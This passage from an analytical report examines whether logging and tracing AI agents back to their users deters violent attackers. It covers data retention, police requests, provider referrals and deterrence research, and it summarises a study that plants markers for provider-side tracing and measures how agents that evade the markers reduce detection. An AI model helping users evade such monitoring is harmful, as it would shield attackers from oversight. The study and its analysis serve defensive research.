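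In the invented case, the shop noticed the order after two weeks. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would probably still have had the log then, even if the user had deleted the conversation immediately. If the shop had taken four months to notice, both the 30-day and the 90-day periods would have run out. Keeping flagged conversations for longer would be unlikely to help, because a safety system has little reason to flag an order for ordinary goods.

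With zero retention, the model's developer would have no conversation to hand over. The company that built the agent might still have its own log, and the police would have to get it from that company.

Conversations that users delete may not be erased on schedule. From May to September 2025, a court order in the New York Times's copyright case forced OpenAI to keep consumer chats that users had deleted. The police can also ask for a particular account's data to be kept. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), its American company will preserve data for up to 90 days after a valid request, and for another 90 days if the authorities renew it. This gives the police time to obtain a subpoena or a warrant, but only if they make the request before OpenAI deletes the data in the ordinary way.

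### From the account to a person

A provider may have much less information about who a user is than about what he did. In its report on government requests for July to December 2025, OpenAI gives a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history as examples of the account data it may disclose. The user enters the name himself and can create a new email address in minutes. Phone numbers and payment cards are usually more useful for identifying him, because a telephone company or bank may have checked the customer's identity.

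When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it offered it only to paying subscribers, so each subscription was tied to a payment. A stolen or prepaid card would make that payment less useful for identifying the user. Providers also commonly record the network address a user logs in from. The police can take that address and the login time to the user's internet company, but if the user connected through a virtual private network, the address will lead them to the network's operator first.

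Providers ask for identity documents mainly when they restrict a capability. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some developers for government-issued identification before giving them access to its most advanced models through its API. This kind of check depends on how capable the model is and has little to do with how dangerous the task is. Someone who wants an agent to book a van or buy tools doesn't need a restricted model, so they would probably never face the check.

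A provider may be able to link several accounts to one user without knowing his name. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes banning a violent user's other accounts and trying to stop him from opening new ones. A link to an older account could help an investigator if the user was less careful when he opened it.

### Legal minimums and maximums

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty to keep logs, but the duty applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and safety components of certain regulated products. A general shopping agent would not normally count as high-risk.

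Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to ensure that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. For remote biometric identification, the article lists the minimum contents of a log, including the start and end of each use. It gives no such list for other systems, so even a high-risk agent would not have to record every instruction and tool call in the form an investigator might want.

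Article 19 requires the company that supplies the system to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for a "deployer", an organisation or professional using the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. A person who uses an agent for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act and has no duty to keep a log.

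These duties do not apply yet. The main high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Kurtz and Krawiecka gave in April 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

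According to the National Law Review, New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 would instead forbid chatbot providers to keep chat logs for more than two years, unless they needed the logs to comply with the bill or another law required them to keep them. A committee approved the bill two weeks after its introduction on 5 October 2026. It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee and has not passed either house.

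The two-year cap would not affect 30-day retention periods, but it would conflict with five-year storage of consumer chats, and perhaps with long storage of flagged conversations if no exception covered them. The bill's definition of profiling excludes the processing of chat logs for user safety, so its profiling rules would not stop providers from searching logs for signs of danger. Each violation would carry a $5,000 penalty, and users could sue over breaches of the privacy rules, so a cautious company might delete its logs well before the two years were up.

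### Three ways for a record to reach the police

Police can make a legal request or an emergency request, or the provider can contact them first. OpenAI's policy explains how the two kinds of request work.

OpenAI requires a subpoena, court order or search warrant before it gives American authorities non-content data, such as a user's name or payment details. It discloses content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. In the invented case, the police might therefore get the user's name with a subpoena, but they would need a warrant to read what he told the agent to do. OpenAI's examples of content are text and files that go into or come out of its services. An agent's tool calls would probably count as content, though the definition does not mention them.

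The policy also requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which is a serious obstacle to tracing an agent's visit to a shop back to a user. With an ordinary Web Bot Auth signature, the police would know the provider, the shop and the time, but not the account they are trying to find. OpenAI might accept a session code or an order number that it could look up, but a request to search every user's log for a visit to one shop does not fit the rule well.

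Police may also not know which OpenAI company serves an unidentified user, because that depends on where the user lives. OpenAI's Irish company serves users who live in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, while its American company serves most others. All requests go through the same online portal, but if the Irish company serves the user, police outside Ireland generally have to use a government-to-government process. OpenAI makes some exceptions when a foreign order meets its legal and human rights conditions.

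OpenAI normally tells a user about a government request before disclosing the user's data. It makes exceptions when the law forbids notice and in cases, such as emergencies, where notice could create danger. Police who want to watch a suspect without alerting him may therefore need a nondisclosure order.

In an emergency, the police can ask OpenAI for data without a subpoena or warrant. They have to describe the danger, explain why there isn't time for ordinary legal process and show how the data would help to prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI then decides whether to disclose anything. Its listed requirements for an emergency request don't include identifying the account unambiguously, so this route may work better than ordinary legal process when police are trying to trace an account from a shop. But an unusual shopping list on its own would be weak evidence of an emergency.

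The table combines OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 with its figures for early 2026. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which gives only the number of requests received.

| Period | Type of request | Requests received | Requests with data disclosed | Accounts disclosed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 | 114 |
| | Content | 13 | 10 | 17 |
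| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| | Content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | – | – |
| | Content | 146 | – | – |
| | Emergency | 28 | – | – |

Total requests rose from 71 to 309 in a year and to 794 in the following half-year. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 65% of non-content requests and 83% of content requests, but for only one of the ten emergency requests. The report doesn't explain why the other requests produced no data. Some may not have met the test, and OpenAI may have had no matching account for others.

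Anthropic reports receiving many fewer requests over the same period. It disclosed data in response to both requests for content and seven of the 20 requests for non-content data. It also received seven requests to preserve data and no emergency requests. Both companies' figures exclude American national security requests, which they report separately in broad ranges.

### When a provider calls the police itself

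A provider makes a referral when it reports a user to the police without being asked. This doesn't depend on a shop noticing anything, and the provider already knows which account is involved.

OpenAI's automated systems search users' content and behaviour for warning signs, and trained staff review what the systems flag. The reviewers can dismiss a case, send it for deeper investigation or find a violation. OpenAI tells only the user about most bans for violence, but it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

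That wording is close to OpenAI's earlier standard. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* quotes a spokeswoman who described it as "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The larger change seems to be in how staff apply it. OpenAI had banned the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada but had not reported them. After the shooting, it told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral.

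OpenAI's threshold still applies to conversations. Its systems can look for patterns across several conversations, so an agent's purchases might make a violent one look more serious. A reviewer is much less likely to see the activity of a user who never mentions violence and gives the agent only ordinary errands.

Anthropic's threshold for reporting users to police is harder to establish. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, argues that Anthropic's policies describe what it may disclose but not who decides, how fast or by what standard. Brinsa, a consultant writing a commentary, could have missed an internal or little-known rule, but he describes two referrals that give some idea of the practice. In August 2026, a user claimed on a Friday afternoon to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company notified San Francisco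 police the next Tuesday morning. Six weeks later, it reported a Florida woman after she told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office.

Both users had made explicit threats, so the cases don't show when Anthropic would report a less obvious plan. The San Francisco report also took almost four days. That might be fast enough for an attack still in preparation, but not for one planned for the weekend.

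Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company disclosed the figure on 30 October but did not say how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. If both figures count the same thing, the new annual rate is more than 25 times the old one.

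Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) contains no count of police referrals for violence. It records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, but the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions. Anthropic gives far more detail on child safety, counting 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for such cases and breaking them down by detection method. It could presumably publish violence referrals in similar detail.

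### What the counts leave unmeasured

OpenAI's request figures don't separate violence from other offences, or agents from ordinary chats. The increase could reflect more users, or more police officers knowing that ChatGPT keeps records. Requests also often come after a crime, when logs can help police investigate it but not prevent it.

Referral counts are a closer measure of interception, but a serious plot and a bad joke count equally. OpenAI claims that its referrals help disrupt violent plots and, as Rijo notes, cites two news reports as support. One concerns the Brazilian farmer, who denies guilt, and the other a cyberstalking case in Florida. These reports cannot establish how many of the 200 or more referrals prevented an attack.

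The referral count alone is not a reliable measure of deterrence. It would fall if people planning violence learned about the monitoring and stayed away from ChatGPT, but it would also fall if detection got worse or the same people moved to self-hosted models. It could rise despite deterrence, because OpenAI made its criteria more flexible and may now report cases that it would once have closed with a ban.

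To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many conversations were flagged before and after users learned about referrals, under the same detection rules, and what the users who left did next. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with data from July to December 2026. It has not committed to publishing any particular measure, and its reports could not show what someone did after switching to a model on their own computer.

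## When the risk of being identified deters an attacker

Nobody can count the people who consider an attack and decide against it. Criminologists have the same problem with ordinary crime, and they have dealt with it partly by working out what a potential offender should consider and partly by observing what happens when the risk of arrest changes. Most of their evidence concerns offences such as robbery, theft and drug dealing, so it applies much better to some attackers than to others.

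### The offender's calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economic essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more satisfaction from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. They don't need to know all the facts or calculate exactly. Suppose an offence is worth $Y$ to someone, the chance of conviction is $p$ and the punishment is equivalent to losing $f$. His expected satisfaction is then

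$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where $U$ converts gains and losses into satisfaction. An increase in either $p$ or $f$ makes the offence less attractive.

It might seem that a government could save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them savagely. In Becker's model this works on people who dislike risk or are indifferent to it, but not on people who enjoy it. For them, a 1% rise in the chance of conviction deters more than a 1% rise in the punishment, because

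$$\frac{U(Y)-U(Y-f)}{f} > U'(Y-f).$$

The left side is the average loss of satisfaction per unit of punishment, and the right side is the loss from adding one more unit to the existing punishment. Someone who likes risk minds each extra unit less than the one before. Judges and others with court experience commonly believed that the chance of conviction mattered more than the sentence. Becker inferred from this that offenders must, on balance, like risk.

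Nagin suggests in *Deterrence*, which draws on his 2013 review, that much of the harm to an offender comes from getting caught, because someone who is arrested can lose his job and his family's respect whatever sentence follows.

Deterrence theorists distinguish the certainty of punishment (how likely it is) from its severity and speed. Nagin finds little evidence that making long sentences longer deters crime. When federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, sought much heavier sentences for gun crimes, researchers found no apparent deterrent effect. People in California who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence did have arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, but the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, studies consistently find that serious crime falls when there are more police on the street.

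There is less evidence on the speed of punishment. Tyler's (2024) review of deterrence research ranks speed second, after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more doubtful, because speed is hard to measure and a person facing prison may prefer to get it over with. But tracing an attacker quickly can stop the attack, which a quick trial can't do.

Nagin's 2013 review also limits the claim about certainty mostly to arrest. Punishment requires an arrest, a prosecution, a conviction and a sentence, each with its own probability, and nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the arrest. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of the review published by the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, adds that there is no evidence that making conviction more likely increases deterrence. An action log that makes conviction easier may therefore deter hardly anyone unless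 it also makes arrest more likely.

### Patrols and detectives

An action log is more like detective work than a police patrol, which weakens the case for it as a deterrent. Nagin distinguishes between police as "apprehension agents", who catch people after a crime, and as "sentinels", whose presence discourages crime, as when a burglar sees a patrol car and walks on. He considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence from policing. He finds only limited evidence that catching criminals deters others, and he doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest much.

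In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the Danish police force, which unintentionally tested how much policing deters crime. Robbery and other street crimes, which visible policing does much to deter, rose sharply, while fraud changed less. Buying goods through an agent looks more like fraud than robbery in this respect, since a police patrol wouldn't see the purchase.

A provider could make its log more visible to users. Before placing an order, the agent could tell the user that the order would carry a signature and that the provider would store the instruction under his account. NIJ argues similarly that the sight of an officer with handcuffs and a radio is more likely to influence a criminal than a new law increasing penalties. A notice on the screen is a much weaker deterrent than the sight of an officer, but it would reach the user while he is deciding whether to go ahead, which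 a retention clause in the terms of service probably wouldn't.

### One weak link

The chance of a trace is the product of the four links described earlier. With invented numbers, suppose that a shop notices one suspicious order in five and that the trail leads to the provider in nine of ten cases. The provider can still find the account half the time, and four accounts in five lead to the right person. The chance of a trace is then

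$$0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.072,$$

or about one in fourteen. The table changes parts of the chain and leaves the rest alone.

| Invented improvement | Chance of a trace |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.072 |
| Every action leads to its provider (0.9 to 1.0) | 0.080 |
| Every account leads to the right person (0.8 to 1.0) | 0.090 |
| The provider always finds the account (0.5 to 1.0) | 0.144 |
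| All three of these links become perfect | 0.200 |
| Shops notice three orders in five (0.2 to 0.6) | 0.216 |

Doubling any link's success rate would double the chance of a trace, but a link that already works 90% of the time can't double. The chance of a trace also can't exceed the success rate of the weakest link, which here is shops noticing one order in five. Tripling the share of orders that shops notice, with the other three links unchanged, would help slightly more than perfecting those three. Most technical work on agent identity goes into the second and third links, and in this example the second has the least room to improve.

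Real values for these links would also differ between users, so an average across all users would hide how unlikely a careful attacker is to be traced. He might choose goods that only one shop in twenty would notice and open an account that leads to him one time in five. His chance of being traced would then be $0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.0045$, or 0.45 per cent.

Small improvements may not change anyone's behaviour. Nagin describes a study by Hjalmarsson of young American men who reached the age at which adult courts would try them. Their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed less crime. In the table, perfect identity checks add 1.8 percentage points to the chance of a trace. Jail for car theft is a different risk from a name in a police file, but the comparison gives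 some reason to expect little from stricter identity checks alone.

### The risk that the attacker imagines

A potential attacker doesn't know the numbers in the table, so he acts on his own estimate of the risk of being identified. He might put it at zero if he has never heard of action logs, or close to 100% if he thinks the provider reads everything.

People's estimates of a risk may not rise when the real risk does. *Arrested Development*, an article on the gap between actual and perceived risk, lists several earlier studies that looked for a link between the two and found no evidence of one. It quotes Nagin's 1998 warning that a policy can deter only if it can change perceptions. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) corrected for a source of error in how researchers measure perceived risk and still found that people ranked punishments by certainty, severity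 and speed in a different order from the real one.

Apel is more optimistic in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concluding that people know legal punishments imperfectly but do respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that matters to them personally. Someone planning an attack has much more reason than an ordinary shopper to find out what his agent records. But if he reads enough to learn about the log, he'll probably also learn how long the provider keeps it and which tools don't keep logs.

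*A comparison of Project Servator and routine stop and search outcomes* describes a British policing scheme that tries to deter terrorists by making security deployments unpredictable. Attackers often need to inspect a target beforehand, which exposes them to detection, and fear makes them plan worse. A provider could similarly tell users that it searches logs for signs of violence without saying which signs. This deterrent would be harder to sustain for years, because a user who runs several suspicious errands and hears nothing may reasonably conclude that nobody is checking.

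### Who fears identification, and when

For a potential attacker, the expected cost of a trace has two parts:

$$\text{expected cost} = q_{\text{before}} \, L_{\text{stopped}} + q_{\text{after}} \, L_{\text{identified}}.$$

Here $q_{\text{before}}$ is the attacker's estimate of the chance that police trace and stop him before the attack, and $q_{\text{after}}$ is his estimate of the chance that they identify him only afterward. $L_{\text{stopped}}$ and $L_{\text{identified}}$ measure how much he would mind each result. Ordinary deterrence relies heavily on the prospect of being identified after the attack.

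For many mass attackers, the second part is close to zero because they don't expect to survive. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. They classed 68 (40%) as intending to die in the attack and another 53 as suicidal beforehand. *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* cites another study with a similar figure, in which 40.5% of American mass shooters from 2000 to 2019 killed themselves or tried to. For mass homicides more generally, *Examining differences between mass, multiple, and single-victim homicides to inform prevention* found that nearly a third of incidents ended in the perpetrator's suicide.

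If an attacker wants fame, $L_{\text{identified}}$ may be negative, because identification is part of the reward. Peterson and colleagues found evidence of a fame-seeking motive in only 12 of the 170 cases. A wish for attention may be more common in terrorism. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* argues that terrorists choose an audience as well as a target. But an attacker who wants attention for a cause may not want it for himself.

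Suicidal attackers can still fear being stopped before they act. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* describes a gunman who kept his violent intentions off the internet until one minute before he attacked, then announced them publicly. He evidently wanted people to know, but not in time to stop him. A log would deter someone like that only if it could get him stopped before the attack, so he would care more about being traced quickly than about a longer prison sentence.

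Deterrence theory fits best when an attacker hopes to escape and resume his life, because he then has something to lose and reason to fear being traced both before and after the attack. Gill, Marchment and colleagues (2020), in *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk*, conclude that terrorists across many ideologies and kinds of organisation weigh security and risk continuously and rationally. *Terrorist decision making*, a summary of lessons on the same subject from the British research centre CREST, draws on more than 80 terrorist autobiographies. These books are useful but slanted evidence, because they include few suicide attackers and because people who write about their past may describe their choices as more calculated than they were.

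Attackers look much less cautious in the records of what they say beforehand. Researchers use the term "leakage" for telling a third party about an intention to do harm. Peterson and colleagues found it in 79 of their 170 cases, or 46.5%. RUSI (2016), a British security think tank, reported that the lone actors in a database of 120 European cases had often announced their intention to commit a terrorist act. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, found that most of 55 lone-actor terrorists were poor at keeping their plans secure and gave themselves away in many ways, usually months or even years ahead.

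Someone who tells a colleague about a planned attack may not be deterred by a log entry. Planning doesn't seem to make attackers discreet. Peterson and colleagues recorded a high degree of planning in 46 cases, and 30 of those attackers leaked their intentions. Most of the 79 attackers in the study who leaked did so in person, often to a partner or a colleague, and only ten did so online. A provider that searches conversations for threats could miss many people who are open about their plans elsewhere.

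However, these studies can't show how many potential attackers fear identification. The American database includes only people who killed at least four others. It omits anyone who gave up and anyone the police stopped because he had talked. Cautious people who gave up without telling anyone would be the hardest to find.

Leakage also varies with suicidality. It occurred in 32% of cases with no sign of suicidality, 43% of those in which the attacker intended to die and 66% of those in which he had been suicidal beforehand. If people who want to survive are more careful, the first group should leak less. But the database relies on public records and treats missing information as "no", so some attackers in that group may have left less evidence of both suicidality and leakage.

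Peterson and colleagues see leakage mainly as a cry for help. In their statistical model, attackers who had received counselling had seven times the odds of leaking, although the plausible range runs from 2 to about 25. None of the measures of fame-seeking predicted leakage. Better documentation could explain part of the link with counselling, because someone whose counselling is on record may also have left more traces of what he said to others. Only three of the 79 who leaked did so to a mental health professional.

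If that interpretation is right, some of these people are ambivalent, and a small obstacle or a sign that somebody has noticed might be enough to make them stop. But traceability could also make them more secretive. Peterson and colleagues warn that an inappropriate response to leakage will deter future leakage. A user who learns that his provider contacts the police may keep his plans to himself without giving them up, and the provider would then lose a warning.

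Agent identification and logs can deter only violence that takes some preparation, and impulsive attackers do little. Someone who takes a knife from the kitchen during an argument does not instruct an agent or consider its log. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* contrasts prepared violence with the impulsive reactions to an immediate threat that account for most violence among individuals.

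An organised group can spread the risk by having one member open the account and another give the instructions, neither of whom has to take part in the attack. *Learning future terrorist targets through temporal meta-graphs* summarises theory in which terrorist groups adapt to their opponents and try to reduce what they expect to lose in pursuing their goals. On that view, a group would treat a traceable agent as another risk to avoid. A group also has more to lose from one careless use of an agent, because a single trace can expose everyone who shared the account or the payment card. It may therefore avoid logged agents more reliably than a lone attacker would, while remaining just as determined to attack.

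### Switching to another route

Displacement means moving to another tool, place or method in response to a control. For example, a user who worries about his provider's log might place an order himself or switch to a self-hosted model.

Economists expected this kind of substitution long before AI agents existed. Becker notes that criminals prefer cash to cheques because cash leaves no record. He thought a rise in crime could explain why Americans held more cash relative to their spending in 1965 than in 1929, though tax evasion probably accounted for much of the extra cash. He also cites evidence that offenders switch between offences as the likelihood and severity of punishment change.

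Terrorists have switched targets too. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* reports that stronger protection for officials and the military led attackers to increasingly prefer places such as schools, transport hubs and restaurants. The protection may well have worked for the people it covered, but the attackers didn't give up violence.

Research on policing, however, suggests that offenders don't always look for another opportunity when one becomes too risky. Nagin describes an experiment in Minneapolis in which police roughly doubled their patrols at randomly chosen "hot spots", the small areas where crime concentrates. Total crime calls fell by between 6% and 13%. A review of nine evaluations of similar schemes found significant reductions in crime in all but two. It found no evidence that much of the crime moved to the surrounding streets,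 and crime in some neighbouring areas fell.

That finding may not carry over to software. A street criminal who moves has to learn a new area, whereas an agent's user can close one program and open a browser. The hot-spot studies also looked mainly at nearby streets and at offenders who commit frequent, opportunistic crimes. Someone who has spent months planning a single attack has more reason to look for another way to carry it out.

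An invented example shows why displacement matters. Suppose a user would regard being traced as a loss of 100 units and is considering three ways of ordering the same goods. Using the provider's agent takes 2 units of effort, ordering by hand takes 6, and setting up a self-hosted agent takes 12. He puts the chance of a trace through the provider's agent at 0.072, as in the chain above. The chance is 0.08 for the other two routes, because shops notice one order in five and his own connection and details then lead to him 40% of the time. The total burden of each route is its effort plus 100 times the chance of a trace.

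| Route | Total cost now | If providers search their logs | If shops notice more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Provider's agent | 9.2 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Ordering by hand | 14.0 | 14.0 | 30.0 |
| Self-hosted agent | 20.0 | 20.0 | 36.0 |

In the second column of figures, providers search their logs, and the chance of a trace through their agents rises to 0.216. This adds 14.4 units to the cost of using the agent, but the attacker can order by hand for 14. The measure therefore raises his cost by only 4.8 units, and he abandons the attack only if it was worth between 9.2 and 14 units to him. In the last column, shops notice three in five suspicious orders, however they were placed. This raises the cost of every route, the lowest to 23.6 units, and he can't avoid the increase by changing tools.

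A measure can drive nearly everyone with violent plans away from agents and still prevent hardly any violence, because its effect depends on the best alternative they have left. Signed identities and logs apply only to the provider's agent, while an alert shop assistant can also notice an order that somebody typed in himself.

Defenders of traceability see the 4.8 units as the purpose of the measure. Ordering by hand takes time and leaves the user's own device and connection in the shop's records. Self-hosting a model requires suitable hardware and some technical skill, and a model small enough for a home computer will usually be less capable than the best ones that providers run. Unless the user hides the self-hosted agent's connection, the shop can also record an address that leads towards his home. He will lose more time if platforms slow down or refuse agents that show no ID, as the 2024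 proposal envisaged for some services.

How much losing a good agent hinders an attacker depends on the task. Someone who needs five ordinary items can easily buy them with a weak model or a browser, so the loss hardly matters. It would matter more for work that needs many steps and constant attention, such as monitoring a target's public appearances for weeks or contacting dozens of suppliers under different pretexts. Doing this by hand might take so long that an ambivalent person drops the plan, or require so many visits and calls that somebody becomes suspicious.

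Many attackers may never switch away from a logged agent. The lone actors that Schuurman and colleagues studied were generally bad at security, and people like them might keep using it even after reading a warning. Their records could then help the police, but only because the log had failed to deter them. Careful people are the most likely to act on a warning, but they are also the most capable of finding another route. The risk of being traced would therefore deter violence mainly among people who take it seriously, aren't strongly committed to the attack, and would find it hard to manage without the agent.

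## Tests of tracing an agent to its user

A threat to identify attackers is credible only if identification works. The previous section used invented figures for every link of a trace, but researchers have begun to measure the two middle links, from an action to a provider and from the provider to an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests. The method usually found the right session when the user did nothing to avoid being traced, but when the user resisted, the results ranged from nearly as good to very poor.

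### Two halves of the evidence

The platform or the victim sees the action and the provider sees the account, but neither record identifies the matching entry in the other. Chocron and colleagues argue that this split is what makes agents hard to trace to their users, and that agents aren't inherently more anonymous than people.

Investigators can already link an agent to its user by hand. Chocron and colleagues accept that platform records, payment trails and legal requests are enough to solve individual incidents, but they see the volume of incidents as the problem. Their method is therefore less necessary for violent plots than for spam or fraud, because police will put far more work into a credible threat to someone's life. It could still save time, which matters if the attack hasn't happened yet.

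The study also covers a harder case than the invented shop order, in which users build their own agents, run them on their own machines and pay a provider only for access to a model. The provider sees the text that enters and leaves the model, but not the agent's actions on other websites. When a consumer agent runs on the provider's computers, by contrast, the log may contain the shop's web address, which the provider can search for.

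### Planting a marker

The method of Chocron and colleagues puts something recognisable in front of the agent and then looks for it in providers' logs:

1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a marker in content that the agent will read, for example in a reply to its message.
2. The authorised party notes when the agent reads the content. It adds a margin on either side for delays and for clocks that disagree.
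3. It sends the marker and this time window to every provider that takes part.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window and ranks the ones that match. It can then warn or suspend the user, or give the result to the authorised party for an investigation.

Because the request goes to every participating provider, the platform doesn't need a signature to know which company to ask. The providers run the searches themselves, so the police don't see unrelated users' conversations.

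The simplest marker is an unusual string of characters, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message from customer support. The provider searches for an exact match. Chocron and colleagues would also accept any sufficiently long piece of text that appears in no other session in the window, so a shop may plant markers unintentionally. In the invented case, the agent probably read an order number on the confirmation page. Police could give that number to the provider two weeks later if the log still existed and the number was long enough to be unique.

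Codes are unreliable if the user is trying to avoid tracing. For that situation, Chocron and colleagues use traits of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. One trait is no use by itself, because plenty of callers are angry. The authorised party therefore draws several traits at random from a long list and keeps the draw secret. If $K$ is the set of traits it drew and $F$ is the set that the provider's software detects in a session, the session matches when

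$$|F \cap K| \ge m,$$

where $m$ is the number of traits required. In the conversation tests the list had 30 traits, which allows 142,506 different draws of five.

Someone also has to get the marker to the agent. This is easy if the agent answers emails or phone calls. Otherwise the authorised party must guess where the agent will go next and leave the marker there. If the guess is wrong, the trace fails, but it doesn't point to an innocent user. The police can't plant a new marker for an agent that places one order and never comes back. They would have a better chance with an agent that spends weeks writing to suppliers or checking where a politician will appear, but only once somebody suspected it.

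### Conversations, web pages and hacking exercises

For the conversation tests, Chocron and colleagues had a language model write 200,000 twelve-turn conversations on everyday topics. The model then rewrote some of the user's turns to show the chosen traits. They used about 180,000 unmarked conversations to measure false matches, which are unmarked sessions that still match.

The web tests used real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers used 10,000 English pages for planting markers and about 200,000 others for measuring false matches.

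In the cyber tests, an agent tried to solve fifteen hacking exercises by finding a hidden piece of text on a purpose-built website. Chocron and colleagues ran 300 sessions without markers, using 150 to set the detection thresholds and the other 150 to measure false matches.

In these tests, the search recovered every reference code from the conversations and every code that reached the model in the hacking exercises. Some codes never reached the model because many agents shorten or reformat a web page before the model reads it. Even when a language model shortened the page, each visible code with results plotted in the study reached the model more than 60% of the time.

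The table gives the results for traits, with five planted each time. The first column of percentages covers users who do not try to avoid tracing. The second covers users who try without knowing the full list of possible traits, and the third covers users who try and know the full list.

| Test | Traits required | Recovered, no evasion | Recovered, evasion without the list | Recovered, evasion with the list | False matches |
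|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The cyber rate in the first column is much less certain than the other two, though all three are similar. It seems to rest on 28 marked sessions, of which the search recovered 27, so one more miss would have lowered it by almost four percentage points. The false-match rate for cyber sessions is also rough, since a single session out of 150 changes it by about 0.7 points.

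### When the user resists

Evasion hardly affected the web results, but a user who knew the list of traits reduced recovery in conversations from 96.4% to 19.2%. Chocron and colleagues assume that such a user may know the list, so secrecy can't be relied on to prevent this drop. Planting more traits helps. With nine traits in a conversation, the search still recovered 92% of the marked conversations from this kind of user when it required two traits to match, and 47% when it required four. But requiring fewer traits produces more false matches.

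These rates change the invented chain from the previous section considerably. Suppose that a shop notices one suspicious errand in five and that four accounts in five lead to the right person. If the police always manage to plant the markers and always pick the right session from the results, the chance of a trace is

$$0.2 \times 0.964 \times 0.8 \approx 0.15$$

for a user who doesn't resist. For one who resists with the list in hand, it is

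$$0.2 \times 0.192 \times 0.8 \approx 0.03.$$

Many attackers would probably be as careless as most of the lone-actor terrorists described earlier, and so belong to the first group. The method is least effective against careful attackers.

Evasion also makes the agent worse at its job. In conversations with nine planted traits, it destroyed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in the messages. In the hacking exercises, the agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17% in one setting and from 31% to 9% in another. These estimates are noisy, and in a third setting the evading agent did slightly better, succeeding 25.0% of the time compared with 21.4% without evasion. They also come from tests with different numbers of traits than those in the table, so it is unknown how much the evasion behind the drop to 19.2% would have hurt the agent's work for the user.

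Avoiding every possible match would have required the agent to give up much more. In the settings that Chocron and colleagues selected, it would have lost 84.0% of its ordinary conversations, 45.9% of its web pages or 42.7% of its cyber sessions. A fraudster who needs hundreds of conversations to find a victim could hardly accept that loss. Someone who wants an agent to make one booking might not mind, and much of the preparation for an attack consists of small errands like that.

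### A list of 1,500 innocent sessions

A false-match rate of 1.5% sounds low until a provider applies it to a busy log. If $N$ innocent sessions are active in the time window and a share $f$ of them match by chance, the provider should expect $N \times f$ false candidates. With 100,000 sessions, that makes

$$100{,}000 \times 0.015 = 1{,}500.$$

The marked conversation would be on this list in 96.4% of cases. A reviewer who picked one candidate at random would find the right one about once in 1,560 attempts. The ranking should improve those odds, because the marked session will often show more of the traits than an innocent one.

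Stricter settings shorten the list but miss more of the sessions the police are looking for. The following table applies rates from Chocron and colleagues to 100,000 invented sessions. The rates are for users who don't resist tracing.

| Test and traits required | Marked sessions recovered | False matches | Innocent candidates per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
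| Conversations, 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
| Web pages, 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web pages, 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 2,000 |
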